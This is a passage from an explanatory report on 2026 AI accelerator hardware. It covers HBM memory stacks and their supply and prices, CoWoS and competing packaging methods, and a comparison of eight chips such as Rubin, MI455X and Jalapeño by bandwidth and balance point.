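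Stacking DRAM dies is expensive. The vias take up space on every die except the top one, and SK hynix's DDR4, an ordinary DRAM, stores 85% more bits per square millimetre than its HBM3. Each extra layer also makes a defect more likely. If 99% of the bonds between layers succeed, 92% of stacks with 8 DRAM dies work, 89% of those with 12 and 85% of those with 16. Real losses grow faster than that, because a small tilt acceptable in one layer may add up to an unacceptable one over many. The stack can't be taller than the processor die next to it, so adding layers requires thinner dies, which warp and break more easily. DRAM also tolerates heat poorly. Patel and colleagues cite data from large cloud companies in which HBM is the leading cause of GPU failures.

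HBM4 has 2,048 data wires, twice as many as HBM3E. In its announcement on Business Wire, JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, specifies up to 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s) on each wire and about 2 TB/s per stack. The standard also doubles the number of independent channels to 32, so the processor can have more separate requests in progress. Flaherty's *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost* lists stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies, each holding 24 or 32 gigabits. A stack of 16 dies of 32 gigabits holds 64 gigabytes, and a stack of 12 dies of 24 gigabits holds 36 gigabytes.

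Memory makers already exceed the standard's speed. At 10 Gb/s per wire, one stack delivers

$$2{,}048 \times 10\ \text{Gb/s} \div 8 = 2{,}560\ \text{GB/s} = 2.56\ \text{TB/s}$$

and six stacks deliver 15.4 TB/s, the figure for Jalapeño. Samsung quotes 11.7 Gb/s for its HBM4 in TweakTown's *Samsung officially ships HBM4 ready for NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin AI chips*, which would give 3 TB/s per stack. HBM3E at its maximum of 9.6 Gb/s gives 1.23.

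### Is Rubin's bandwidth really 22 TB/s?

Shan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Nvidia was running Rubin's HBM4 at 9.6 Gb/s per wire, which doesn't match the announced bandwidth of 22 TB/s. The number of stacks is fixed at eight, so Rubin's bandwidth depends only on the speed of each wire.

| Speed per wire | Bandwidth with eight stacks | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 Gb/s | 13.1 TB/s | Nvidia's original plan |
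| 9.6 Gb/s | 19.7 TB/s | Shan and colleagues |
| 10 Gb/s | 20.5 TB/s | Nvidia's plan in September 2025 |
| 10.7 Gb/s | 22 TB/s | Nvidia's announcement in January 2026 |

Nvidia kept raising its speed target for HBM4 because of AMD. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) attributes the move to 10 Gb/s per pin to pressure from AMD, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) gives the same reason for the last increase. AMD's MI455X has more memory stacks, so it can reach a similar bandwidth with a lower data rate per pin, and Nvidia had to ask for faster memory. The memory makers had trouble supplying it. According to Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher*, all three had to revise their designs because Nvidia wanted more than 11 Gb/s.

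Both figures are probably right. Nvidia's July 2026 description of the chip gives a maximum, "up to 22 TB/s". Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* relays a report that early shipments would be closer to 20 TB/s, and 9.6 Gb/s works out to about 19.7 TB/s. Later Rubins with faster memory may reach the full 22 TB/s. At 19.7 TB/s, the single-user limit in the example drops from 630 tokens per second to about 560, and the balance point rises to about 1,780.

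### GDDR, LPDDR and SRAM

GDDR7, the memory on graphics cards, carries about three times as much data per wire as HBM4 but has far fewer wires. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7. In *Another Giant Leap*, SemiAnalysis expected it to have 512 data wires running at 32 Gb/s, which gives 2 TB/s. Rubin gets ten times as much from 16,384 slower wires. At 2 TB/s, the 70-billion-parameter model would produce fewer than 60 tokens per second for one user. Prefill needs much less bandwidth, so cheaper memory could be worthwhile there. SemiAnalysis put GDDR7 at less than half the price of HBM per gigabyte, although that was before the large rises in DRAM prices in 2026.

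LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, has plenty of capacity but even less bandwidth. Nvidia's Vera CPU, the companion to Rubin, can have 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X. That is five times as much memory as Rubin has, but its bandwidth is only 1.2 TB/s. If the weights were stored there, one user would get about 34 tokens per second. LPDDR is more useful for data that the accelerator doesn't need right away. Patel and colleagues describe systems that keep active KV caches in HBM, less active ones in ordinary DRAM and rarely used ones on flash drives.

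SRAM has more than enough bandwidth but too little capacity. It usually uses six transistors to store a bit, while DRAM uses one transistor and a capacitor. Amazon's Trainium3 has 256 mebibytes of SRAM in its main buffers, so the weights of the example model alone would fill about 130 chips. A few companies have built chips that keep the weights in SRAM, and they use many of them together. Other companies use HBM as a compromise. It is slower than SRAM and costs more to make than other DRAM, but no other memory lets a few chips hold a large model and still read it hundreds of times a second.

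### Three suppliers

Almost all the HBM in the leading chips comes from SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives these estimates of their revenue shares:

| Maker | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% |
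| Micron | 21% | 18% |

Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimates its third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, up 33% from the second quarter, and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, up 11%, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*. But Bernstein bases its estimates on regional export statistics, and its growth rates imply that the two companies were already almost level in the second quarter. Applying the same growth rates to the shares in the table leaves SK hynix ahead. The gap seems to have narrowed a lot, but it is less certain which company leads.

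Samsung gained ground with HBM4, which it began shipping in mass quantities in February 2026. SK hynix had trouble with the memory's data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. Both companies now supply memory for Rubin. Shan and colleagues think Samsung is also the likely supplier for Jalapeño, whose HBM4 is newer than the HBM3E in most other custom chips. Amazon buys HBM directly from the makers instead of leaving the purchase to a design partner, which Patel and colleagues say lowers its costs.

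Nvidia is by far the largest buyer of high-bandwidth memory. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'* (박, 2026) reported that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month by December 2026. Each rack has 72 GPUs with eight memory stacks each, so this product alone uses at least 576,000 stacks a month.

The supply chain also has bottlenecks further upstream. In April 2025 Hanmi, whose machines bond the layers of HBM stacks, withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's factories after SK hynix placed a large order with a competitor. Patel and colleagues thought that without them, SK hynix would have had to stop shipping its most important products within months, perhaps weeks. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

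### Shortage and prices

The International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, dates the HBM shortage to 2025 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) summarises a Korea Economic Daily report that the price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack could rise from about $600 to $1,300 in 2027. The cost of the eight stacks in each Rubin GPU would then rise from $4,800 to $10,400, adding about $400,000 per rack.

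HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for factory capacity, and ordinary DRAM has become extremely profitable. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that total DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter of 2026 to more than $192 billion. Samsung earned $72.8 billion of that and SK hynix $55.3 billion. If Bernstein's estimates are about right, HBM made up only 12 to 14% of either company's DRAM revenue. A memory maker that doesn't like the price of HBM can make ordinary DRAM instead, and SK hynix did move some capacity to server and low-power DRAM when its HBM4 was late. This is probably a big part of why HBM buyers face such a steep price increase.

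Buyers have responded with long-term contracts. SK hynix has agreements with 14 major customers and had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). Contracts also slow price increases. About half of all DRAM purchases now have a price ceiling, which is one reason the research firm TrendForce expects smaller price increases in the fourth quarter. It forecasts increases of 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20% with HBM included (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가*).

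The HBM shortage has started to change chip designs. Nvidia had planned 1 terabyte of HBM for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. By August 2026 it was testing versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. A month later, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia was moving the chip from stacks of 12 DRAM dies to stacks of 8. Nvidia has also asked for more 8-die stacks for Rubin. Supply, heat and packaging yields all contributed to that request, according to Wang (2026) in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*.

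Shorter stacks reduce performance less than one might expect, because a stack with 8 dies has the same 2,048 data wires as one with 12. In the example with 4,096-token conversations, eight short stacks would hold 192 gigabytes, enough for the weights and 117 users instead of 188. The chip would read through this smaller memory in less time, so each user would get 115 tokens per second instead of 77. With a third less DRAM, total output would fall only 7%, from 14,400 to 13,400 tokens per second. The loss is larger for models whose weights fill most of the memory, and the biggest models would need more chips just to fit. Still, when DRAM is this expensive, giving up capacity to keep bandwidth seems sensible.

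### Custom base dies

So far the companies have mostly bought the same memory. HBM4 could change that, because its base die can contain more complex logic than those of earlier generations. Samsung, for instance, makes its base die on a 4-nanometre logic process. A buyer could in principle move some of its own circuits onto the base die and get memory that its competitors don't have.

In August 2026 Nvidia announced a design of this kind, NVHBM. It moves the memory controller from the processor into the base die and replaces the interface between them with a narrower one. Nvidia promises up to 30% more bandwidth, 15% lower memory power and up to 25% more space for compute on the processor die than with standard HBM4E, the next version of HBM. If it delivers that bandwidth, decode could produce up to 30% more tokens per second.

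Nvidia plans to use NVHBM, its custom high-bandwidth memory, in its own future GPUs. It also plans to offer the memory to companies that design custom chips, if they join NVLink Fusion, its programme for connecting other companies' chips to its network. The first partner is Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, which hasn't said which chip will use NVHBM (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*). Several memory makers are to supply the same design, so customers won't have to test and approve a different one for each maker.

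Adopting NVHBM would make the chips more alike, since a Trainium with NVHBM would use the same memory controller as Nvidia's GPUs. Weng (2026), in *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, sees NVHBM as an attempt by Nvidia to extend its control from GPUs to the memory of custom chips.

A company could instead design its own base die, which might benefit a large buyer with an unusual workload. But it would have to get the design working with each memory maker or depend on a single one, which is a serious risk during a shortage. Even Nvidia cut back on customisation in its first HBM4 to speed up production, according to TrendForce. For the next few years, companies seem more likely to adopt Nvidia's design than to develop their own.

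## How does advanced packaging join the parts?

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires but is only about a centimetre wide. If the wires ran side by side in one layer, each wire and the gap next to it would have to fit into 5 micrometres. On an ordinary circuit board, a wire and its gap take up about 200 micrometres, so a layer has room for 50 wires and a single stack would need about 41 layers for its data alone. The solder balls that connect a package to a board are also too widely spaced, often 0.8 millimetres apart, so only about 150 fit in a square centimetre.

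A silicon interposer solves both problems. It is a thin sheet of silicon under the processor and the HBM stacks, usually with wiring but no transistors. Manufacturers print the wiring with the same kind of machines they use for chips, so a wire can be less than a micrometre wide. Even with wires and gaps a full micrometre wide, 5,000 wires fit into a centimetre. The dies connect to the interposer through microbumps, dots of solder about 50 micrometres apart, 40,000 of which fit in a square centimetre. Vias through the silicon carry power and outside signals to the layer below. Engineers call this 2.5D packaging because the dies lie side by side on another piece of silicon.

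### Assembling a CoWoS package

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly:

1. TSMC makes many interposers on one wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across.
2. It tests the processor dies, places the good ones and the HBM stacks on the wafer, and melts the microbumps to connect them.
3. It fills the gaps under and between the dies with resin, which holds them in place.
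4. It grinds down the back of the wafer until the vias show, adds larger solder bumps and cuts the wafer into modules.
5. TSMC or an outside assembler mounts each module on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board made of resin and copper. The substrate spreads the connections far enough apart for the server's main board.

TSMC introduced CoWoS in 2011 and now has three versions, according to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*. In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. This works well for small packages, but an interposer larger than the reticle limit needs several exposures that line up exactly, and large pieces of silicon warp. When a package cools by 200°C after soldering, the substrate shrinks several times as much as the silicon. Across a package 88 millimetres wide, the difference can reach 0.2 millimetres, which is more than the spacing of the solder bumps that join the two. This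 mismatch bends the package and can crack the joints.

CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges inside a layer of organic material. The densest connections, such as those between a processor die and its HBM, run through the bridges, and the rest run through coarser copper wiring in the organic layer. This reduces warping and cost and leaves room for more HBM. CoWoS-R has no silicon in the wiring layer. Nvidia uses CoWoS-L for its AI GPUs, CoWoS-R for its Vera CPUs and CoWoS-S for network switches. I-Connect007 reports that TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main packaging for AI chips through 2028.

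SoIC, another TSMC method, stacks dies without solder. TSMC polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, lines up the copper pads on one die with those on the other, and presses and heats the dies until the copper fuses. The pads can be less than 10 micrometres apart, which allows more than 10,000 connections per square millimetre, compared with 400 for microbumps. In a face-to-face stack, the wired sides of the two dies meet, so signals travel the shortest distance. However, heat from one die has to escape through the other. When SoIC and CoWoS are used together, SoIC joins the processor dies into a stack and CoWoS connects the stack to memory.

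### Why one die became several

A lithography machine can print a die of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A designer who wants more silicon than that has to use several dies, called chiplets.

Smaller dies also waste less silicon. If defects fall at random with an average density D, the chance that a die of area A has none is

$$Y=e^{-AD}$$

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 800 mm² dies work, compared with 67% of 400 mm² dies. Splitting a large die into two halves yields more working processors only if the manufacturer tests the halves before assembly and pairs the good ones, because both halves of a random pair work in only 0.67 × 0.67 = 45% of cases. With testing, silicon that would make 100 large dies gives 67 working processors instead of 45.

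In practice the gain is smaller. The halves need circuits to exchange data, and if these add 10% to the area of each half, the 67 processors become 59. Large dies also do better than the formula suggests, because designers include spare cores and switch off defective ones. Meta's MTIA 400, for example, has a spare row of processing elements.

Assembly can also go wrong, and a single bad connection can ruin the package. As with the layers of an HBM stack, each added part raises the chance of failure. If each part attaches successfully 99% of the time, a package with twenty parts works 82% of the time. Raising the success rate for each part to 99.9% raises the package's to 98%. Every failure also wastes the good parts, including $4,800 of HBM in a package like Rubin's. Chiplets therefore only make sense for a manufacturer that can test dies reliably and almost never damages them during assembly.

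### Three packages

Nvidia's Rubin has two processor dies, both at the reticle limit. Nvidia gave up the yield advantage of smaller dies to get twice as much silicon as one exposure can print, with 336 billion transistors in total. A link called NV-HBI joins the two dies. If each die read evenly from all eight HBM stacks, half of the memory traffic would cross this link, or 11 TB/s at Rubin's full memory bandwidth. That is about three times the 3.6 TB/s bandwidth between the GPU and the rest of its rack. Programs can reduce this traffic by keeping data in the memory next to the die that uses it, a strategy Nvidia mentions in its description of the chip.

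AMD's MI455X has many more pieces. Its eight compute dies use N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and AMD bonds them on top of dies made with N3P, a version of the 3-nanometre process. The lower dies hold the shared cache and the connections between the compute dies, and other N3P dies handle input and output. AMD can therefore reserve the newest process for the circuits that gain most from it. CoWoS-L connects the whole assembly to twelve HBM4 stacks. ServeTheHome notes that powering and cooling all of these dies is difficult.

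The larger package also makes AMD's memory easier to obtain. With twelve stacks, each wire has to carry only 7.6 Gb/s to reach a total of 23.3 TB/s, so AMD does not need the fast grades of HBM that Rubin needs.

Broadcom's 3.5D XDSiP, a platform for its customers' chips, stacks dies face to face with SoIC and places the stacks next to HBM with CoWoS. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that a package can hold up to twelve HBM stacks and more than 6,000 mm² of silicon, compared with about 2,500 mm² in conventional 2.5D designs. In February 2026 Broadcom began shipping the first 2-nanometre chip based on the platform, which has four compute dies, one input/output die and six HBM modules.

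The comparison with 2,500 mm² seems out of date. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the company's October 2026 earnings call that TSMC was already mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit, or about 4,300 mm². The figures may also measure different things. Broadcom's total presumably counts both layers of a stack, while TSMC's describes the area underneath. Stacking is still an advantage because it adds silicon without widening the package, which would make it more likely to warp.

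### Who gets the capacity

The most recent detailed estimates come from the investment bank Morgan Stanley in September 2026, in a report that 金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论* (2026) summarises. The bank puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 130,000 wafers a month in 2026, 200,000 in 2027 and 260,000 in 2028. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gives TSMC's target as 125,000 a month. Morgan Stanley estimates the following yearly demand, which includes wafers from other assemblers:

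| Buyer | Wafers, 2026 | Share | Wafers, 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 56% | 1,222,000 | 49% |
| Broadcom | 300,000 | 22% | 484,000 | 19% |
| AMD | 130,000 | 9% | 345,000 | 14% |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 3% | 180,000 | 7% |
| Marvell | 26,000 | 2% | 90,000 | 4% |
| Others | 118,000 | 8% | 188,000 | 7% |
| Total | 1,394,000 | | 2,509,000 | |

These numbers change quickly. In August, Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* put AMD's 2027 demand at 530,000 wafers, about 50% above Morgan Stanley's September figure. Older estimates are also still being repeated. Tom's Hardware gave Nvidia about 60% of capacity, or 595,000 wafers, in May 2026, but SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) shows that Morgan Stanley had published the same numbers in July 2025. The bank then expected total demand of 1 million wafers in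 2026 and has since raised that forecast by almost 40%. The order of the three largest buyers seems much more certain than the individual figures.

A company's share of CoWoS is also a poor guide to how many accelerators it can make. Of AMD's 345,000 wafers in 2027, about 210,000 are for Venice, a server CPU. Morgan Stanley expects the remaining 135,000 to yield 1 to 1.3 million GPUs, or 7 to 10 per wafer. For Microsoft's much smaller Maia 200, the bank's figures imply 20 to 30 per wafer. But AMD's MI455X has about four times the peak 4-bit speed of a Maia 200, so AMD probably doesn't use more packaging for the same amount of computing.

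### Packaging, wafers or memory?

Packaging was the main bottleneck early in the AI boom. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, July 2023) named CoWoS as the primary limit on accelerator supply. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. More dies would have been available if phone and computer makers had given some up, but other buyers had very little CoWoS capacity or HBM to give up.

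Supply constraints changed in 2026 because most leading accelerators moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process at about the same time. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated that AI would use just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They considered 3-nanometre wafers the main bottleneck and memory the next, and described CoWoS supply as tight but easing. They estimated that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs to be made, if the memory and packaging were available.

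Some disagreed that packaging was easing. In July, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found all three in short supply in September. In October, TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, but TSMC hadn't confirmed this.

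Leading-edge wafers still look like the tightest limit at the end of 2026, followed by HBM and then packaging. One reason is that TSMC can expand packaging faster. Packaging equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. A 3-nanometre factory takes much longer to build, and the additional one TSMC announced in October isn't due to start production until the first half of 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre lines to 3 nanometres, as Morgan (2026) describes in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*. Wei said in October that the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

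Morgan Stanley's 2027 forecast also includes some spare packaging capacity. The bank expects average 2.5D capacity of 250,000 wafers a month across all suppliers, or 3 million for the year, compared with CoWoS demand of 2.5 million. That surplus could disappear if new lines start late. But in *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips*, Faisal (2026) reports that the bank recently cut its forecast from 2.38 million chips because of competition for 3-nanometre capacity and shortages of components and data-centre infrastructure.

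HBM is harder to rank. A company that can't get enough of it can put less in each chip, as Nvidia is considering for Rubin Ultra, but no accelerator works without processor dies. Memory could still become the tighter limit if HBM prices double in 2027, as expected.

### Alternatives to TSMC's packaging

Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) places small silicon bridges in the package's substrate, so it doesn't need an interposer. CoWoS-L is similar, but its bridges sit in a separate layer above the substrate. A company that switches to EMIB therefore changes its supplier more than its design. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vias through the bridges, which give power a more direct path to the dies above.

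EMIB is already in use. Morgan Stanley lists Trainium3 as one of the main chips using an earlier version, EMIB-M, so Tom's Hardware overstates the case in saying all the leading custom chips depend on CoWoS. Google's TPUs will be a larger test. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) describes a reported order for 2028. Morgan Stanley is somewhat more cautious, expecting Intel to package nearly 3 million units of a TPU called Humufish by the end of 2028, at least 2 million of them in that year. This press report and analyst's estimate should carry less weight than an announcement by Google or Intel.

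Intel would have to expand quickly to deliver that many. Morgan Stanley expects EMIB-T capacity to grow from the equivalent of about 5,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 to between 40,000 and 45,000 in 2028. Humufish is also nine times the reticle limit. Wei said in October that he believed only TSMC could produce even five-reticle packages in volume, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. TSMC's own nine-reticle version is still in development. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would take over if a competitor failed to deliver, Wei didn't answer directly, but said TSMC's top priority was getting customers' products to market.

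Google's order might not hurt TSMC. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), TSMC's management said in July that packaging was so scarce that competitors would help its wafer business. Intel can use EMIB to package dies made by TSMC, which relieves the packaging shortage but not the wafer shortage.

Samsung offers 2.5D packaging under the name I-Cube. It also makes HBM and processor dies, so in principle it could supply a whole accelerator. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI chips and a place in Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Because these orders are for chip manufacturing, they are only weak evidence of demand for I-Cube.

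Outside assemblers are a closer substitute because they can perform versions of CoWoS itself. Nvidia has already used one, Amkor, to package H200 GPUs for China. Morgan Stanley expects capacity outside TSMC to reach 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, split about evenly between Amkor and the Taiwanese group ASE. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that several American companies have also placed large orders with Powertech, which has developed its own equivalent of CoWoS-L.

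So far, though, the assemblers have expanded more slowly than Morgan Stanley expected. This is one reason the bank cut its 2027 forecast for AMD's Venice from 5.6 million CPUs to 4.4 million. TSMC now has to provide about 80,000 CoWoS-L wafers for Venice, which takes some capacity away from AI GPUs.

Another option is to replace the round wafer with a rectangular panel. A nine-reticle package is about 88 millimetres square. Only four or five fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, using about half of its area. A 310-millimetre square panel would hold nine and use 72%. TSMC is developing a version called CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate), mainly to control the cost of very large packages. Panels need new equipment and don't prevent warping, which Longport's *Morgan Stanley* lists among the remaining problems for the largest designs.

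TrendForce reports a mid-2027 target for pilot production of CoPoS and expects Nvidia's Feynman, a future GPU platform, to use it first. Morgan Stanley forecasts the equivalent of only 5,000 to 10,000 wafers a month in 2028 and 10,000 to 20,000 in 2029. The 2028 figure is at most 4% of the CoWoS capacity that Morgan Stanley expects TSMC to have that year.

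## How alike are the leading chips of 2026?

All eight chips have matrix units and HBM in one package, but the packages vary widely in size. The largest, AMD's MI455X, has 16 times the peak 4-bit speed and three times the memory of the smallest, Amazon's Trainium3. In this table, peak speeds are for dense 4-bit arithmetic, in petaflops, and bandwidths are in terabytes per second. Dashes mark missing figures.

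| Chip | Process | Compute dies | Peak | HBM | Bandwidth | SRAM | Power | Packaging | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | N3P | 2 | 35 | 288 GB HBM4, 8 stacks | 22 | — | 1,800–2,300 W | CoWoS-L | Shipping |
| MI455X | N2 | 8 | 40.3 | 432 GB HBM4, 12 stacks | 23.3 | 192 MB | — | SoIC, CoWoS-L | Due to ship (August) |
| TPU 8t | N3 family | 1, probably | 12.6 | 216 GB HBM3E, 6 stacks | 6.5 | 128 MB | — | CoWoS | Announced |
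| TPU 8i | N3 family | 2 | 10.1 | 288 GB HBM3E, 8 stacks | 8.6 | 384 MB | — | CoWoS | Announced |
| Trainium3 | 3 nm | 2 | 2.5 | 144 GB HBM3E, 4 stacks | 4.9 | 256 MiB | — | EMIB-M | Shipping |
| Maia 200 | 3 nm | 1 | 10 | 216 GB HBM3E, 6 stacks | 7 | 272 MB | 750 W | CoWoS | In use |
| MTIA 400 | — | 2 | 12 | 288 GB HBM3E, 8 stacks | 9.4 | — | 1,200 W | — | Announced |
| Jalapeño | N3P | 1 | 13.4 | 216 GB HBM4, 6 stacks | 15.4 | — | 700 W | CoWoS | Samples (August) |

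Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, some through their talks at Hot Chips. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), for example, reports OpenAI's figures. Rubin's power range comes from Shan and colleagues, who give 900 to 1,150 watts for each compute die. The description of Trainium3's packaging comes from Morgan Stanley. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still labeled Google's two chips "Coming soon" in November, although Google may already be using them internally.

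Published comparisons give Rubin 25, 35 or 50 petaflops at 4 bits. Nvidia's peak figure with sparsity is 50. mirrorfrog's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform Deep Dive* halves that to get 25, presumably because sparsity doubled the peak speed of earlier Nvidia GPUs. But Shan and colleagues give 17.5 dense petaflops for each of Rubin's two dies. The total of 35 matches the figure Nvidia lists for training, and it means sparsity adds only 43% on Rubin.

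Meta presented a figure of 12 petaflops for the MTIA 400 at Hot Chips, according to ServeTheHome, though some sources give 18. Jalapeño's figure of 13.4 petaflops is for a revised version that was still in the factory in August. OpenAI ran its published benchmarks on the first version.

Much of the difference in peak speed comes from the number of dies: Rubin has two and Jalapeño has one. All three dies are about the same size and use the same process, and each Rubin die is only 31% faster than Jalapeño's. Each Rubin die also draws more power. At 1,800 watts, Rubin has about 19 teraflops per watt, the same as Jalapeño.

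### The 36-gigabyte stack

Each of the eight chips has 36 gigabytes of HBM per stack. The companies have given the number of stacks for most of the chips. For Jalapeño, Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* counted six HBM modules in photographs. Trainium3's bandwidth is also consistent with its four stacks, since four HBM3E stacks at their maximum speed deliver 4.9 TB/s.

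Both HBM3E and HBM4 come in 36-gigabyte stacks of 12 DRAM dies, so the companies all bought the same capacity per stack from the same few suppliers and chose how many stacks to put around their processors. This is strong evidence that the chips share parts, but it is little help in judging whether the companies would have made the same choice with more options.

The pattern is also recent and may not last. Google's previous TPU, Ironwood, had 192 gigabytes in eight stacks, or 24 gigabytes each. A Rubin chip with 8-die stacks would also have 192 gigabytes. NVIDIA already describes Rubin's capacity as "up to" 288 gigabytes.

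Bandwidth per stack varies much more. HBM3E stacks deliver from 1.08 TB/s on the TPUs to 1.23 TB/s on Trainium3, and HBM4 stacks from 1.9 TB/s on the MI455X to 2.75 TB/s on Rubin. Google's low figure seems to be deliberate. The TPU 8t has 12.5% more memory than Ironwood but 11.5% less bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* passes on an analysis that Google accepted slower memory to improve yield and reduce cost.

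### Balance points

Peak speed and bandwidth both grow with the size of the package, but their ratio, the balance point, doesn't, so it is better for comparing designs. The next table applies it to the earlier example, a dense model with 70 billion 4-bit weights, and again leaves out the KV cache. The last column is the time each chip needs to read all of its HBM once.

| Chip | Balance point (operations per byte) | Users needed to reach it | Most tokens per second for one user | Time to read all HBM |
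|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | 510 | 130 | 140 | 29 ms |
| Jalapeño | 870 | 220 | 440 | 14 ms |
| TPU 8i | 1,170 | 290 | 246 | 33 ms |
| MTIA 400 | 1,280 | 320 | 269 | 31 ms |
| Maia 200 | 1,430 | 360 | 200 | 31 ms |
| Rubin | 1,590 | 400 | 629 | 13 ms |
| MI455X | 1,730 | 430 | 666 | 19 ms |
| TPU 8t | 1,930 | 480 | 187 | 33 ms |

Trainium3 has the lowest balance point because it is no faster at 4 bits than at 8. It is less unusual at 8 bits, because the balance points of Rubin and the MI455X fall to about 800 and 860. The balance points of the other seven chips range from 870 to 1,930, a little more than a factor of two.

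During decode with 100 users, the model needs 400 operations for each byte of weights, and memory bandwidth limits every chip in the table. Jalapeño could use 46% of its peak and the TPU 8t only 21%. Their peaks are similar, so Jalapeño would be 2.4 times as fast. In prefill with a long prompt, both could run near their peaks, and Jalapeño would be only 6% faster. A company that mostly does prefill or training would rarely use all the memory bandwidth it paid for on Jalapeño, and one that mostly does decode would have idle matrix units on the TPU 8t.

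The spread hardly matters for long conversations, because reading the KV cache involves so few operations per byte that memory bandwidth alone limits speed on all of these chips.

Speculative decoding has the opposite effect. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it uses each weight it fetches several times for a single user. With eight tokens per pass, Jalapeño would reach its balance point at 27 users and the TPU 8t at 60. Some of that arithmetic is wasted, though, because the large model rejects some of the predicted tokens.

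The type of memory separates the chips more clearly than the balance point does. Chips with HBM4 can read all of their memory in 13 to 19 milliseconds, while chips with HBM3E need 29 to 33. When weights and caches fill the memory, each user can get 54 to 76 tokens per second from the HBM4 chips but only 30 to 34 from the HBM3E chips. This difference may disappear as the other custom chips follow OpenAI's to HBM4.

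All of these numbers are upper limits. ServeTheHome reports that in AMD's tests, the MI455X reached only half of its peak 4-bit speed, but its bandwidth in the attention step of decode was 20 TB/s, or 86% of its peak. These results give a balance point of about 1,000 instead of 1,730. This estimate is rough because AMD measured the bandwidth with 8-bit numbers, but it suggests that differences in software efficiency can be as large as the differences in the table. OpenAI also acknowledged that Jalapeño produces tokens well below the rate its bandwidth alone would allow.

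### On-chip memory

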